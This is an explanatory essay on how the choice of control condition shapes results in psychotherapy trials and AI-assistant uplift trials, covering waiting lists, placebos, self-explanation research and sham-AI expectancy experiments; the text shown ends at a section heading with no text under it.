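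Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that waiting lists artificially hold patients back and that researchers should stop using them. A more ordinary explanation is that usual care often includes treatment. Patients who see a doctor about their depression should do better than patients who see nobody, even if waiting does no harm. To test whether waiting itself is harmful, researchers need to compare it with no treatment.

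Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, compared waiting lists with no treatment indirectly. (A nocebo effect is harm caused by negative expectations.) If CBT beats a waiting list by a wide margin in some trials and beats no treatment by a narrower margin in others, this implies that no treatment is better than waiting. From 49 trials with 2,730 participants, they estimated that the odds of recovering substantially were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues collected, about 16% of waiting-list patients saw their symptoms fall by half. Odds 2.9 times as high would mean about 36% with no treatment.

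That would be a lot of harm from a waiting list, and the estimate is shaky. The odds ratio's confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.7, or from 20% to 52%. The difference also disappeared when the team tried to adjust for publication bias, and The Mental Elf, a blog about mental-health research, noted that only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias. Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with 123 trials and 12,596 participants in *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*. The odds ratio fell to 1.93, or 27% on the same scale, but the interval still excluded 1. Waiting probably does hold people back, but by less than the first estimate suggested.

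One possible reason, mentioned in *The Other Side of the Coin*, is that patients on a waiting list postpone their own efforts because help is on the way. People in a no-treatment group have no such reason to wait, since researchers tell them that the trial will not treat them. The paper also mentions negative expectations about a condition that patients know to be inactive. *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* discusses another possibility, "resentful demoralization", in which people who hoped for help with their drinking become irritated or disheartened and make less effort to cut down.

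More recent reviews mostly fit the pattern. In *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026), group treatment had an effect of 0.89 against waiting lists and minimal attention, 0.28 against usual care, and −0.12 against active controls, although the interval for the last estimate ran from −0.74 to 0.49. *The efficacy of psychological interventions for anxiety in Parkinson’s disease* (2026) is an exception. It reports a smaller effect against waiting lists (0.35) than against usual care (0.67), but with five or six trials of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

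Waiting lists are sometimes the right control. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* points out that in the UK, where long waits are normal, a waiting list may be what patients would otherwise get.

### Weak placebos and strong ones

Michopoulos and colleagues also compared psychological placebos with a waiting list and estimated an odds ratio of 2.03, hardly different from the 1.93 for no treatment. Placebo pills did better, at 2.66. The intervals are wide and the trials recruited different patients, so this ranking may not be real, but it fits a suspicion that many psychological placebos were never much like therapy.

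Baskin, Tierney and colleagues (2003), in *Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy*, tested that suspicion by separating structurally equivalent placebos from inequivalent ones. In an inequivalent comparison, the therapy group might get twelve individual hours with an experienced clinician, while the placebo group would meet a student a few times and have to keep to neutral subjects.

Therapies beat structurally inequivalent placebos by a little under half a standard deviation, but their advantage over structurally equivalent ones was negligible. Much of the benefit credited to technique in earlier trials therefore appears to have come from differences between therapy and placebo in time, training and freedom to talk.

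There are two reasons for caution. Nobody randomly assigned trials to have good or bad placebos, so the two sets of trials may differ in other ways, such as the disorders they treated. A very good placebo may also contain real treatment. If an experienced therapist spends twelve hours letting a depressed patient talk about whatever matters to her, the patient may work out by herself what CBT would have taught her. The placebo would then be so much like the treatment that researchers could no longer detect the treatment's effect. Structural equivalence keeps researchers from crediting the technique with the effect of extra attention, but it makes them more likely to miss a real effect of the technique.

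Many fields can't yet make either one. *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions* (2026), a meta-analysis of treatments for bulimia and binge eating, found that most controls were waiting lists and that no trial compared CBT with a psychological placebo.

### Taking a treatment apart

Component studies avoid placebos by comparing two versions of a real treatment. Researchers either remove an ingredient to see whether patients do worse (a dismantling study) or add one to see whether they do better (an additive study). Every patient gets a credible therapy, and the psychologist Thomas Borkovec argued that therapists have more confidence in a partial treatment than in one with no specific content.

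The best-known example is *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues, 1996), which randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments. The first group got only "behavioural activation", which encourages people to become active again. The second group also learned to deal with negative automatic thoughts. The third got the full therapy, which also tries to change patients' deepest beliefs about themselves. The three groups did about equally well, both at the end of treatment and later on, even though changing those deepest beliefs was what cured depression according to the theory behind the therapy.

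Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, pooled 27 comparisons of this kind. The larger packages did slightly worse than the smaller ones, with an effect size of −0.20 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.15). Ahn and Wampold concluded that the ingredients theorists consider important are not what makes therapy work.

Equal results in a component study can't show that common factors are enough, because both groups get specific ingredients. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, point out that if chemotherapy plus radiation cured no more patients than either one alone, nobody would conclude that cancer treatment works through attention and hope. Removing an ingredient may also weaken the ones that remain, which would make the removed ingredient look more important than it is. The order of treatment can have the opposite effect, because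 patients tend to improve most in the first weeks. Whatever the therapist does first then looks effective, and anything later looks dispensable.

These studies were also far too small. Therapies beat placebos by an effect size of about 0.48, and a single ingredient might account for half of that, or 0.24. Bell and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 0.24 takes more than 250 people in each group. The average study had 23 per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of 0.84 or larger. Even Jacobson and colleagues, with about 50 people per group, would probably have missed anything much smaller than 0.56.

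Bell and colleagues pooled 66 studies and analysed the two designs separately. Removing an ingredient made no difference on average (0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.12). Adding one improved the symptoms that the therapy targeted by 0.14 at the end of treatment and by 0.28 at follow-up. Extra time doesn't seem to explain this, because the gain at the end of treatment was the same whether or not the added ingredient came with extra sessions. So specific ingredients do seem to matter a little, but a trial that stopped at the last session would have missed half of the benefit seen at follow-up.

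### Researchers who want a treatment to win

Adding ingredients helps, but oddly, removing them does no harm. Bell and colleagues suspect this is partly due to allegiance, a researcher's own belief in one of the treatments being compared. Researchers add an ingredient because they think it will work, and often remove one because they think it's superfluous. Ten of the 30 dismantling studies tested a trauma therapy in which patients move their eyes from side to side while recalling what happened to them, and many of the researchers apparently wanted to debunk the eye movements.

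Allegiance doesn't have to involve dishonesty. Some psychologists argue that researchers favour certain treatments because earlier evidence supported them, in which case their predictions should come true fairly often. Others have found signs of actual bias. Either way, allegiance can easily weaken the control condition. Someone who has spent ten years developing a therapy will train its therapists carefully and write a good manual, but has little reason to design a good placebo. The therapists who deliver the placebo know it is supposed to do worse, and patients may pick this up from them. Researchers can measure how much patients come to expect from a placebo, but few do.

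Many placebos would fail the test that Ahn and Wampold used to select comparisons. The smaller treatment package still had to be coherent and credible. They also required a trained therapist who met patients face to face, and at least two of four further signs that somebody intended the treatment to work, such as a manual or a citation to an established method.

In AI research, allegiance can bias the choice of control in either direction. A company gains from a weak control when it wants to sell an assistant, and from a strong one when it has to show that the assistant wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A reviewer who only looks for controls that are too weak would miss one that is too strong. It would be better for someone who expects the control to do well to design it, and for both sides to agree on it before anyone collects data.

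### Advice on choosing a comparator

Psychologists responded to this by writing guidance. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009), in *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials of Psychological Interventions*, warned that a trial's result can depend as much on the control as on the treatment. They distinguished controls that researchers design, such as an attention placebo, which can be matched to the treatment, from controls that clinics determine, such as usual care. Gold, Enck and colleagues (2017), in *Control Conditions for Randomised Trials of Behavioural Interventions in Psychiatry*, added two considerations, the existing evidence for the treatment and the risk to patients in a weak control. A waiting list is tolerable for people with mild insomnia, for example, but not for people who may be suicidal.

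The disagreements continued, and *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* reports that they were serious enough for the National Institutes of Health to convene an expert panel. The panel, Freedland and colleagues, put a trial's primary purpose ahead of every other consideration.

*Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of RealConsent2.0* shows this in practice. RealConsent2.0 is a web program that encourages young men to step in when alcohol is involved and someone may be at risk of sexual violence. To test whether it works at all, its developers chose to compare it with *Taking Charge*, an unrelated web program that takes up a similar amount of attention. That comparison couldn't show whether RealConsent2.0 works better than version 1.0, so they had to compare the two versions as well.

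Researchers also have to describe the control properly. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of consensus recommendations for stroke rehabilitation, recommends reporting both the planned control and the one participants received. Without this information, readers can't tell what the treatment was tested against and may compare effects that aren't comparable. In the trials covered by *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?*, every drug trial used a placebo pill, while the therapy trials used 14 waiting lists, 28 usual-care groups and 20 other controls. If therapy looks better than medication in such trials, the waiting lists may be the reason. Uplift figures for AI assistants are also hard to compare when they come from trials with different controls.

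### Applying this to AI trials

The criteria for structural equivalence translate fairly directly:

| Feature | Equivalent therapy placebo | Equivalent chat control |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Same number and length of sessions | Same time limit, with a similar share of it spent chatting |
| Format | Individual sessions if the therapy is individual | Same chat window, with typed messages |
| Training | Equally trained therapists | Equally long tutorial for users |
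| Attention | A therapist who listens | A reply to every message, at a similar speed |
| Freedom to discuss the problem | Patients can raise whatever troubles them | Users can describe the task they are working on |

The freedom to discuss the problem is probably the easiest feature of a control condition to get wrong. A control group that chats with a bot about holidays for half an hour matches the AI group in typing time and novelty, but its members never explain their bug to anyone. Any benefit of explaining it would therefore be wrongly attributed to the model.

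Long productivity trials can also turn into waiting-list trials by accident. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to half its programmers in March and promises it to the others in June. A programmer waiting for access may put off a tedious rewrite until June, when the assistant can do it. Her spring output falls, so the assistant appears to have raised productivity by more than it did. To avoid this, the company could make no promises about later access during the trial, or assign specific tasks with deadlines before June.

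Component studies suggest ways to separate the parts of the model's contribution. Researchers could dismantle an assistant by giving one group a version that explains errors but never writes code. They could also run an additive trial in which everyone has search and one group also gets a worksheet for describing bugs. In both cases they should expect small differences and recruit enough people to detect them. Finding no difference between two small groups wouldn't prove that a component is useless.

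### Where the comparison with therapy fails

Depression trials mostly measure how patients feel, and patients know whether they got the therapy. Someone who is grateful to her therapist may report fewer symptoms than she has. Gratitude can't bias the score this way when a program checks whether a bug fix is correct. Expectations can still raise a debugging score, but only by changing what the programmer does, such as how long she keeps trying. Placebo effects in therapy trials are therefore a poor guide to the size of nonspecific effects on tasks with an objective score.

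Depression also often lifts without treatment. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites trials that compared a treatment, a placebo and no treatment, in which spontaneous change accounted for about 35% of the apparent effect of treating depression. A software bug, however, remains until someone fixes it. People get better at a task with practice, but a control group using ordinary search gets the same practice.

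A bigger difference is that an AI model can do the work for the user, such as writing a whole program, which sympathetic listening could not achieve. A therapist can't recover on a patient's behalf, so every therapy has to work through the patient's own thoughts and actions, and many kinds of conversation could plausibly prompt those. The Dodo bird verdict therefore doesn't show that uplift is mostly nonspecific. It is a better guide to tasks in which the user has to do the thinking and the model only comments.

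Software also makes some problems of placebo design easier. A chatbot follows the same script for every user, and it has no commitment to a theory, which can bias how a therapist delivers a placebo. But its users are harder to fool, because most people who join an AI trial have used a capable chatbot and will recognise a poor one after two or three replies. A patient who has never had therapy may not know what a good session is like. Comparisons with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, have this problem with users' prior experience.

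Finally, the control group can get hold of the treatment, which is called contamination. Patients in a usual-care group get whatever treatment is available in their community, as Munder, Geisshüsler and colleagues describe it, and a determined patient on a waiting list can look for a private therapist. That takes weeks and costs money, whereas a control participant in an AI trial can open an assistant in seconds. Disappointment at being in the control group of a therapy trial therefore tends to exaggerate the benefit of the treatment, because discouraged patients improve less. In an AI trial, disappointment could do the same, or it could hide the benefit by leading control participants to use an assistant anyway. Researchers can't tell which happened from the scores alone, so they need to record what control participants did.

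## How much people gain by explaining a problem themselves

Education researchers have tested whether people understand or solve a problem better when someone asks them to explain it, which is a narrower question than whether a sympathetic listener helps. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much of an AI assistant's uplift could come from the user's own explaining.

### What explaining does

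A student whose search routine never stops may think she understands it because every line looks familiar. When she tries to explain why the position decreases on each pass, she has to connect that line with the purpose of the loop, and she may discover that she can't. She can often fill that specific gap from what she already knows, which *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) calls inference generation. Explaining can also lead people to revise a mental model, the picture they use to predict how something will behave.

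Correcting a wrong mental model is harder than filling a gap in knowledge, because a wrong model can be coherent, and students who hold one don't feel that anything is missing. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) used a text to teach eighth-grade students about blood circulation, and over half of them had a coherent but wrong model of it. About two-thirds of the students who had to explain the text to themselves replaced a flawed model with the correct one.

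Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, add that explaining draws attention to the structure of a problem and away from its surface details, so people can use what they learned on problems that look different. They don't count restating a text or listing the steps one took as self-explanation, because neither requires an inference. By that standard, a user who pastes in fifty lines of code and types "this never stops" has done almost no self-explanation.

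### Experiments with prompts

The research began in 1989, when Chi and colleagues watched students learn physics from worked examples, which are problems printed with their solutions. The successful students explained more to themselves, connecting each step to a principle and working out when the step applied. But they may have explained more because they already understood more.

The 1994 circulation study tested this by experiment. Fourteen students had to explain each line of the text after reading it, while ten others read the text twice. The students who explained improved more between the first test and the last, and within that group, understanding was best among those who explained most. But they also spent about two hours on the text, while the others spent a little over one. Some of the slower students came back for another session, and spreading study over several sessions also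 improves learning.

Bisra, Liu and colleagues pooled the later experiments in a 2018 meta-analysis, which Bisra's thesis reports in full. It covers 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants, and the average effect size in favour of explaining is 0.55 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). With bell-shaped scores, the average person in a group asked to explain would beat about 71% of the comparison group. The effect depends a good deal on what the comparison group did:

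| Comparisons included | Number | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.55 |
| Comparison group got no extra explanation or activity | 41 | 0.67 |
| Comparison group got a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| Comparison group used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| Explaining group took longer | 16 | 0.72 |
| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 0.41 |

Bisra also calculates that it would take 274 unpublished studies with no effect to bring the average below 0.1. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an illusion, but the calculation doesn't show how much smaller the average would be if every study had been published.

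### How much of the gain is extra time

Explaining takes time, and people with more time usually learn more. Time may account for part of the gain, since the table shows an effect of 0.41 when both groups took equally long and 0.72 when the explaining group took longer. But the evidence is thin. The equal-time figure comes from 291 people, with a confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.65, and the variation with time was not statistically significant. Most of the studies didn't report how long each group took. In mathematics, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found that the effect didn't depend on whether the researchers had controlled for time.

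A control group can also spend the extra time that explaining takes on something useful. In *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) taught elementary-school children to solve equations such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many children that age think the equals sign means "add everything up". One group explained why given answers were right or wrong, a second solved the same problems without explaining, and a third solved additional problems to fill the time. The children who explained did clearly better than those who only solved the same problems. Their advantage over the children with extra practice was modest and appeared on only some parts of the test.

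So time doesn't explain the whole effect, but 0.55 is probably too high to apply to an AI trial, because search users read documentation, try things out and look at other people's solutions while AI users write prompts. The comparisons with equal time or another study technique are closer to that situation, and they suggest an effect of 0.3 to 0.4.

### Giving reasons and thinking aloud

Most of these studies tested what people had learned. For uplift trials, it matters more whether explaining helps someone solve the problem they are working on. Psychologists have tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Five disks take at least 31 moves and six take at least 63, so researchers can count the unnecessary moves even if the player says nothing.

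Gagné and Smith (1962), in *A study of the effects of verbalization on problem solving*, gave high-school boys puzzles with three, four and five disks. One group was told to state a reason aloud for each move, one to look for a general rule, one to do both, and one to do neither. Everyone then solved a six-disk puzzle without having to speak. The boys who had given reasons solved it better and gave better descriptions of how to solve such puzzles. Those who had followed both instructions did best.

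In *Effects of Verbalization, Tempo, and Problem Size on Problem Solving*, Hallgren (1976) tested whether giving reasons also helps while people are solving the puzzle. He randomly assigned 84 psychology students to give a reason for each move, think aloud, or work silently. Half of each group had to wait at least seven seconds between moves. The students who gave reasons made the fewest unnecessary moves. On the six-disk puzzle, none of them took a particular detour with the largest disks, while 42% of the silent group and 92% of those thinking aloud did.

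When a forced wait made all three groups take about equally long over each move, the students who gave reasons still did better. Waiting also helped by itself, reducing the average number of unnecessary moves on the six-disk puzzle from 116 to 74, so both giving reasons and having time to think seem to matter. Users in an AI trial also get time to think while they wait for a reply, which is one more reason to match the speed of replies in a control chat.

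People can benefit from explaining a problem to themselves without saying their reasons aloud. Hallgren describes a 1971 experiment by Wilder and Harvey in which one group stated reasons aloud and another only thought of them. Both groups made fewer unnecessary moves than people given no special instructions. The benefit therefore seems to come from looking for reasons, and a listener or a text box may help mainly by getting people to do that.

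Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies of people who talked while they worked. People who only voiced their thoughts performed about as well as people who worked silently, while those who had to describe or explain their thinking in specific ways performed better, according to Blech's (2025) summary of the results in *Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi*.

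Despite that average, talking through a problem may sometimes hurt performance. Hallgren's students who thought aloud did worse than the silent group on the six-disk puzzle and repeated the same sequences of moves more often. He suggests that talking took up attention they needed for the puzzle. The effect may also depend on the kind of task. *Verbalization and problem solving* compared 40 people who worked silently with 40 who talked as they worked. Talking hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones.

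Giving reasons doesn't always help either. Blech asked 89 people to solve four-disk puzzles silently, while thinking aloud, or while explaining where they were moving each disk and why. Explaining took the most time and made no overall difference to the number of unnecessary moves. It seemed to help people who already knew the puzzle and hurt beginners, but neither effect was statistically significant on its own. In another experiment, reported in *Learning to Solve the Tower of Hanoi*, Blech tested 153 people and again did not find the expected benefit.

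Puzzle size could explain some of the disagreement. Hallgren found a larger benefit with six disks than with five, and Blech's puzzles needed at most 15 moves. Someone who can see the whole solution has little use for a plan. Blech suggests that beginners were also overloaded, since they had to find a strategy and put it into words at the same time. Still, these are small experiments with one artificial puzzle. The evidence that explaining improves later understanding is much stronger than the evidence that it helps people solve a problem on the spot.

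### When explaining doesn't help

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found that prompting mathematics students to explain the material themselves had a small to moderate benefit on tests taken immediately after the lesson. They found much less evidence that it lasts or appears in ordinary classrooms. The benefit was larger when students got help with explaining, such as training beforehand or a partly written explanation to complete. Prompting can also draw students' attention to one part of the material at the expense of another.

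Explaining may not help once people have been given the important idea. In two of the team's studies, children were first taught what the equals sign means, and prompting them to explain then didn't improve their results further. The researchers suspect that the lesson had already given the children the inferences they would otherwise have made themselves. An AI model's answer could replace the user's own explaining in the same way. It may not always replace it fully, though, because the meta-analysis found that people who explained the material themselves did better than people who were given an explanation.

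A further problem is that a programmer looking for a bug doesn't know which lines are correct, whereas Rittle-Johnson and colleagues advise teachers to have students explain correct material or explain why a common mistake is wrong. If our student starts by explaining why the position *should* decrease, she may come up with a plausible reason and stop suspecting the faulty line. Kuhn and Katz (2009) saw something similar when they asked middle-school students to explain their own predictions about an experiment, which were often wrong. The students later made fewer claims based on evidence than students who hadn't explained anything.

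### Explaining to a listener

People usually write to a chatbot as if to another person. Bisra's meta-analysis left out studies in which people explained something to someone else, because self-explanations serve a different purpose. A self-explanation only has to make sense to the person who produces it, and it can stay in her head. Someone writing for a reader has to supply the background, which may reveal a hidden assumption but also takes time to explain things she already knew.

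Having a listener can make people work harder. In *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect* (2009), Chase, Chin and colleagues had eighth-grade students learn biology with Betty's Brain, a program in which the user teaches a cartoon character. All used the same software, but some believed they were teaching the character and others believed they were learning for themselves. Those who thought they were teaching spent more time on activities such as reading and learned more. The difference was largest among students with low grades.

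This is a neat experiment because only the belief about the listener differed. Its result doesn't transfer easily to AI assistants, because a student feels some responsibility for a pupil that knows only what she has taught it, but she expects a chatbot to know more than she does. The extra study time may also account for much of the extra learning.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect for programmers who talk to rubber ducks. Nine comparisons in Bisra's meta-analysis involved computer science, with an average effect of 0.76. But those studies measured how well students learned the material, whereas programmers use ducks to find bugs. Parreira's experiment with a robot and a giant duck had no silent group. A direct test would give programmers the same bugs and the same time, and randomly assign some to explain the code to a duck and others to work silently. It should also include a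 group that only narrates what it is doing, because research on thinking aloud suggests that narration alone won't help much.

### From the classroom to a trial score

In the invented debugging trial, where the standard deviation was 15 points, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would equal the entire uplift of 6 points. But explaining could account for all 6 points only if every AI user explained the problem fully and no search user explained anything.

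Search users also have to put their problem into words. A query such as "loop never ends item not in queue" is short, but it already isolates the important symptom. If the student then finds a forum post about somebody else's loop, she has to work out how that code differs from hers, which is self-explanation too. What matters for uplift is how much more the AI group explains. Suppose that explaining a problem fully adds 6 points, and that doing part of the explaining adds a proportional share. Then

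contribution to uplift = 6 × (share explained with AI − share explained with search)

If AI users do 70% of the possible explaining and search users do 30%, AI users gain 2.4 points more from explaining than search users do. If AI users do only 10%, they gain 1.2 points less.

Even 2.4 points may be an overestimate, because the 0.4 comes mostly from tests of learning, while a trial usually scores one piece of work. A student can understand loops better after explaining her code and still run out of time before she fixes the bug. Explaining is most likely to raise a trial score if the task is long enough for an early insight to help later, and if participants already know enough to work out the answer. A novice who has never heard of a necessary laboratory technique can't discover it by explaining her plan more carefully.

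### When the assistant makes explaining unnecessary

Whether AI users explain more or less than search users depends partly on how much they have to tell the assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants in the AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution. Participants could get the answer by typing "answer?", so they didn't need to describe the problem.

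After a series of practice problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Experiment | People recruited | Solved alone: AI group, control | Skipped: AI group, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 354 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 667 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
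| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who got their answers from the AI. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a test given before the practice problems, and the difference in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Because this was also the largest trial, the evidence that AI use makes people give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems on their own is stronger, since the effect appeared in all three experiments.

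In the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI users how they had used the assistant. About 61% said mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This fits the idea that people lose something when they stop working problems out themselves, but participants chose how to use the AI. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems might not reveal differences in motivation or in skill at harder ones.

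It isn't clear that the AI did any damage beyond replacing practice. The control group had worked through about a dozen fraction problems, while many AI users had mostly copied answers. Annoyance at suddenly losing the assistant may also have played a part. The researchers tried to account for this by giving the second control group a sidebar and removing it at the same point. But that sidebar only showed solutions the participants had already seen, so losing it was hardly comparable to losing an assistant that could give every answer.

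The second trial matters for any study in which the same people work first with AI and then without it. Their unaided score would be about 71%, compared with 77% for people who had never used the AI. Using 71% as the baseline would add 6 points to the apparent uplift, so such studies should at least vary the order of the two conditions and check whether it affects the scores.

Professionals doing longer tasks can also produce better work without learning more. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested Boston Consulting Group consultants on data-science tasks outside their normal skills. The abstract gives the sample as 573, although 986 consultants took part in the trial and 487 submitted work on the tasks. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4. The other learned to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers,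 and similar public resources. Both groups got 20 minutes of training, so this control was better matched than one that leaves people with only a search engine.

The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on a coding task, 20 higher on a statistics task and 17 higher on a prediction task. Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on.

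This makes it less likely that self-explanation produced much of the uplift. If the ChatGPT users had scored higher because explaining the problems to themselves improved their understanding, some of that understanding should have shown in their answers to the questions afterwards. The inference isn't certain, because a short set of questions could miss what they had learned and half of the consultants never submitted any work. The researchers also chose tasks that GPT-4 couldn't complete alone, so the users had to contribute something. Current models could do more of the work, leaving users even less to explain.

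Other trials found similar results. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version of the assistant designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework also did worse later.

These lower unaided scores suggest that some AI users think less about the problem than they would have without the model. If so, explaining the problem may reduce their uplift, and the model's content has to make up for the loss.

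The gains from explaining a problem complicate the matched session. People who chat with a partner that never gives answers may explain their problem for the whole half hour, while people with a real model may stop after the first good reply. If search users score 60, AI users 66 and users of the answerless chat 64, the usual subtraction attributes 2 points to the model's content and 4 to the form of the session. But if the AI users hardly explained anything, those 4 points come from explaining that the control group did and the AI users mostly didn't.

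Researchers can compare how much each group explained by counting how often people state a cause, give a reason or make a prediction in their chat logs and search histories. Pasted code and restated instructions shouldn't count. The logs will miss explanations that people keep to themselves, so it would help to ask them after the task what caused the bug and why the fix works. If the control group explained far more than the AI group, the matched session's score measures how much explaining can help people who are made to do it, and shouldn't be used to estimate how much explaining helped the AI users.

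## How much believing in AI help changes performance

A student who knows that she has an AI assistant may do better simply because she believes it will help. Researchers have tested this by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. This belief usually raised expected performance (how well people thought they would do) and often raised judged performance (how well they thought they had done), but it made little or no difference to measured performance, such as the number of bugs they fixed. Higher expectations and self-ratings are therefore not evidence of an expectancy effect on uplift.

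### Experiments with sham AI

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble words in a web browser. They recruited 369 people for the first experiment and analysed the results of 255, excluding the rest mainly for misunderstanding the instructions. The researchers told one group that they would get no help, a second that an AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would read signs of stress from their webcams and choose puzzles accordingly. In reality, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

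People who heard about the error-based AI expected to do better than the control group did, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, compared with 70.6% for the control group. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations, and the people who heard it solved 67.6%.

In the second experiment, 100 new participants each tried 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it. The analysis included 75 of the participants. This time the webcam story clearly raised expectations, perhaps because each person could compare the two conditions. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and they solved about 24 either way. Their forecasts for the AI condition were accurate on average, but they underestimated how well they would do alone.

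Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. Everyone did 200 trials with an AI supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress, and 200 with it supposedly off. About half of the 64 people in the final sample had read that the AI improved performance, and the rest had read that it made users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with the AI on.

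An online follow-up with 90 people used only the negative description and left out the letter task. Some participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. They no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall.

In the most recent experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse to click on targets of various sizes and distances. The researchers told the students in one round that predictive AI was correcting the cursor's path, and in another that an AI was adapting the mouse to signals from a sensor under their other hand. They staged a setup error to make the story convincing. Expectations rose by about two points on a seven-point scale, but speed, errors and perceived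 workload did not differ significantly. Some students still described the mouse as smoother or faster.

| Experiment | Estimate with sham AI | Estimate without | Measured with sham AI | Measured without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, second experiment (Kosch and colleagues) | 24.4 of 40 | 21.1 of 40 | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Letters (Kloft and colleagues) | 142 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 90.07% | 89.35% |
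| Pointing (von Felten and colleagues) | 5.6 out of 7 | 3.6 out of 7 | 5.6 bits per second | 5.5 bits per second |

The estimates for the letter task are averages of what people said before and after it. Bits per second measures pointing speed and accuracy together.

### Weighing the mixed results

Only the letter experiment found a measured improvement with a sham AI, and it was tiny. People responded about 7 milliseconds faster and got one or two more letters right out of 200, although they had estimated about 13 more. Practice during the session sped them up more, by 23 milliseconds.

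The evidence for this small gain is weaker than it looks. The difference in speed was 0.12 standard deviations in an analysis of 58 people. With those numbers, a simple comparison of each person's two averages would not come close to statistical significance. Kloft and colleagues instead modeled individual trials, allowing people to differ in overall speed but not in how they responded to the AI label. This can make the estimate look too certain. The effect was also no larger among people who said they had believed in the AI, which would be surprising if belief caused it.

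The null results have limits too. The published test statistic for the second word-puzzle experiment implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse with the sham AI to 6 points better. Scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations remains possible. A benefit that large would be three quarters of the uplift in the invented debugging trial.

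Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected higher scores solved more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.25 in the first experiment. This could reflect ability, since people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect a good score. In the second experiment, those who expected a bigger advantage from the AI did better with it than without it, with a correlation of 0.28. General ability explains this less easily, but practice might, because people made their second forecast after finishing the first 40 puzzles. Anyone who had improved by then could both predict and achieve a higher score in the second half. Von Felten and colleagues found no significant correlation between expectations and performance.

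Belief may also change how people approach a task. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, fitted people with an electrode cap that supposedly sharpened their thinking by playing an inaudible sound. The 27 people in the analysis turned over cards to win points, at the risk of turning over one that lost them many points. They expected 480 points with the cap on and 347 with it off. On average they did not take clearly more risks with the cap on, but those who expected the largest gains did. Because the game was rigged, it couldn't show whether belief improved their skill. In an uplift trial, similar overconfidence might lead someone to attempt a harder fix, or to skip a test that would have caught a mistake.

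All these tasks were short, separate trials, so participants could gain little by persisting. A word puzzle with a 45-second limit can't show whether a hopeful student would keep working on a bug for another hour. The participants also never talked to the sham AI. So belief probably has a small effect on objectively scored work in short tasks, but these experiments can't show how large the effect is in trials lasting hours or weeks.

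### When developers thought AI had made them faster

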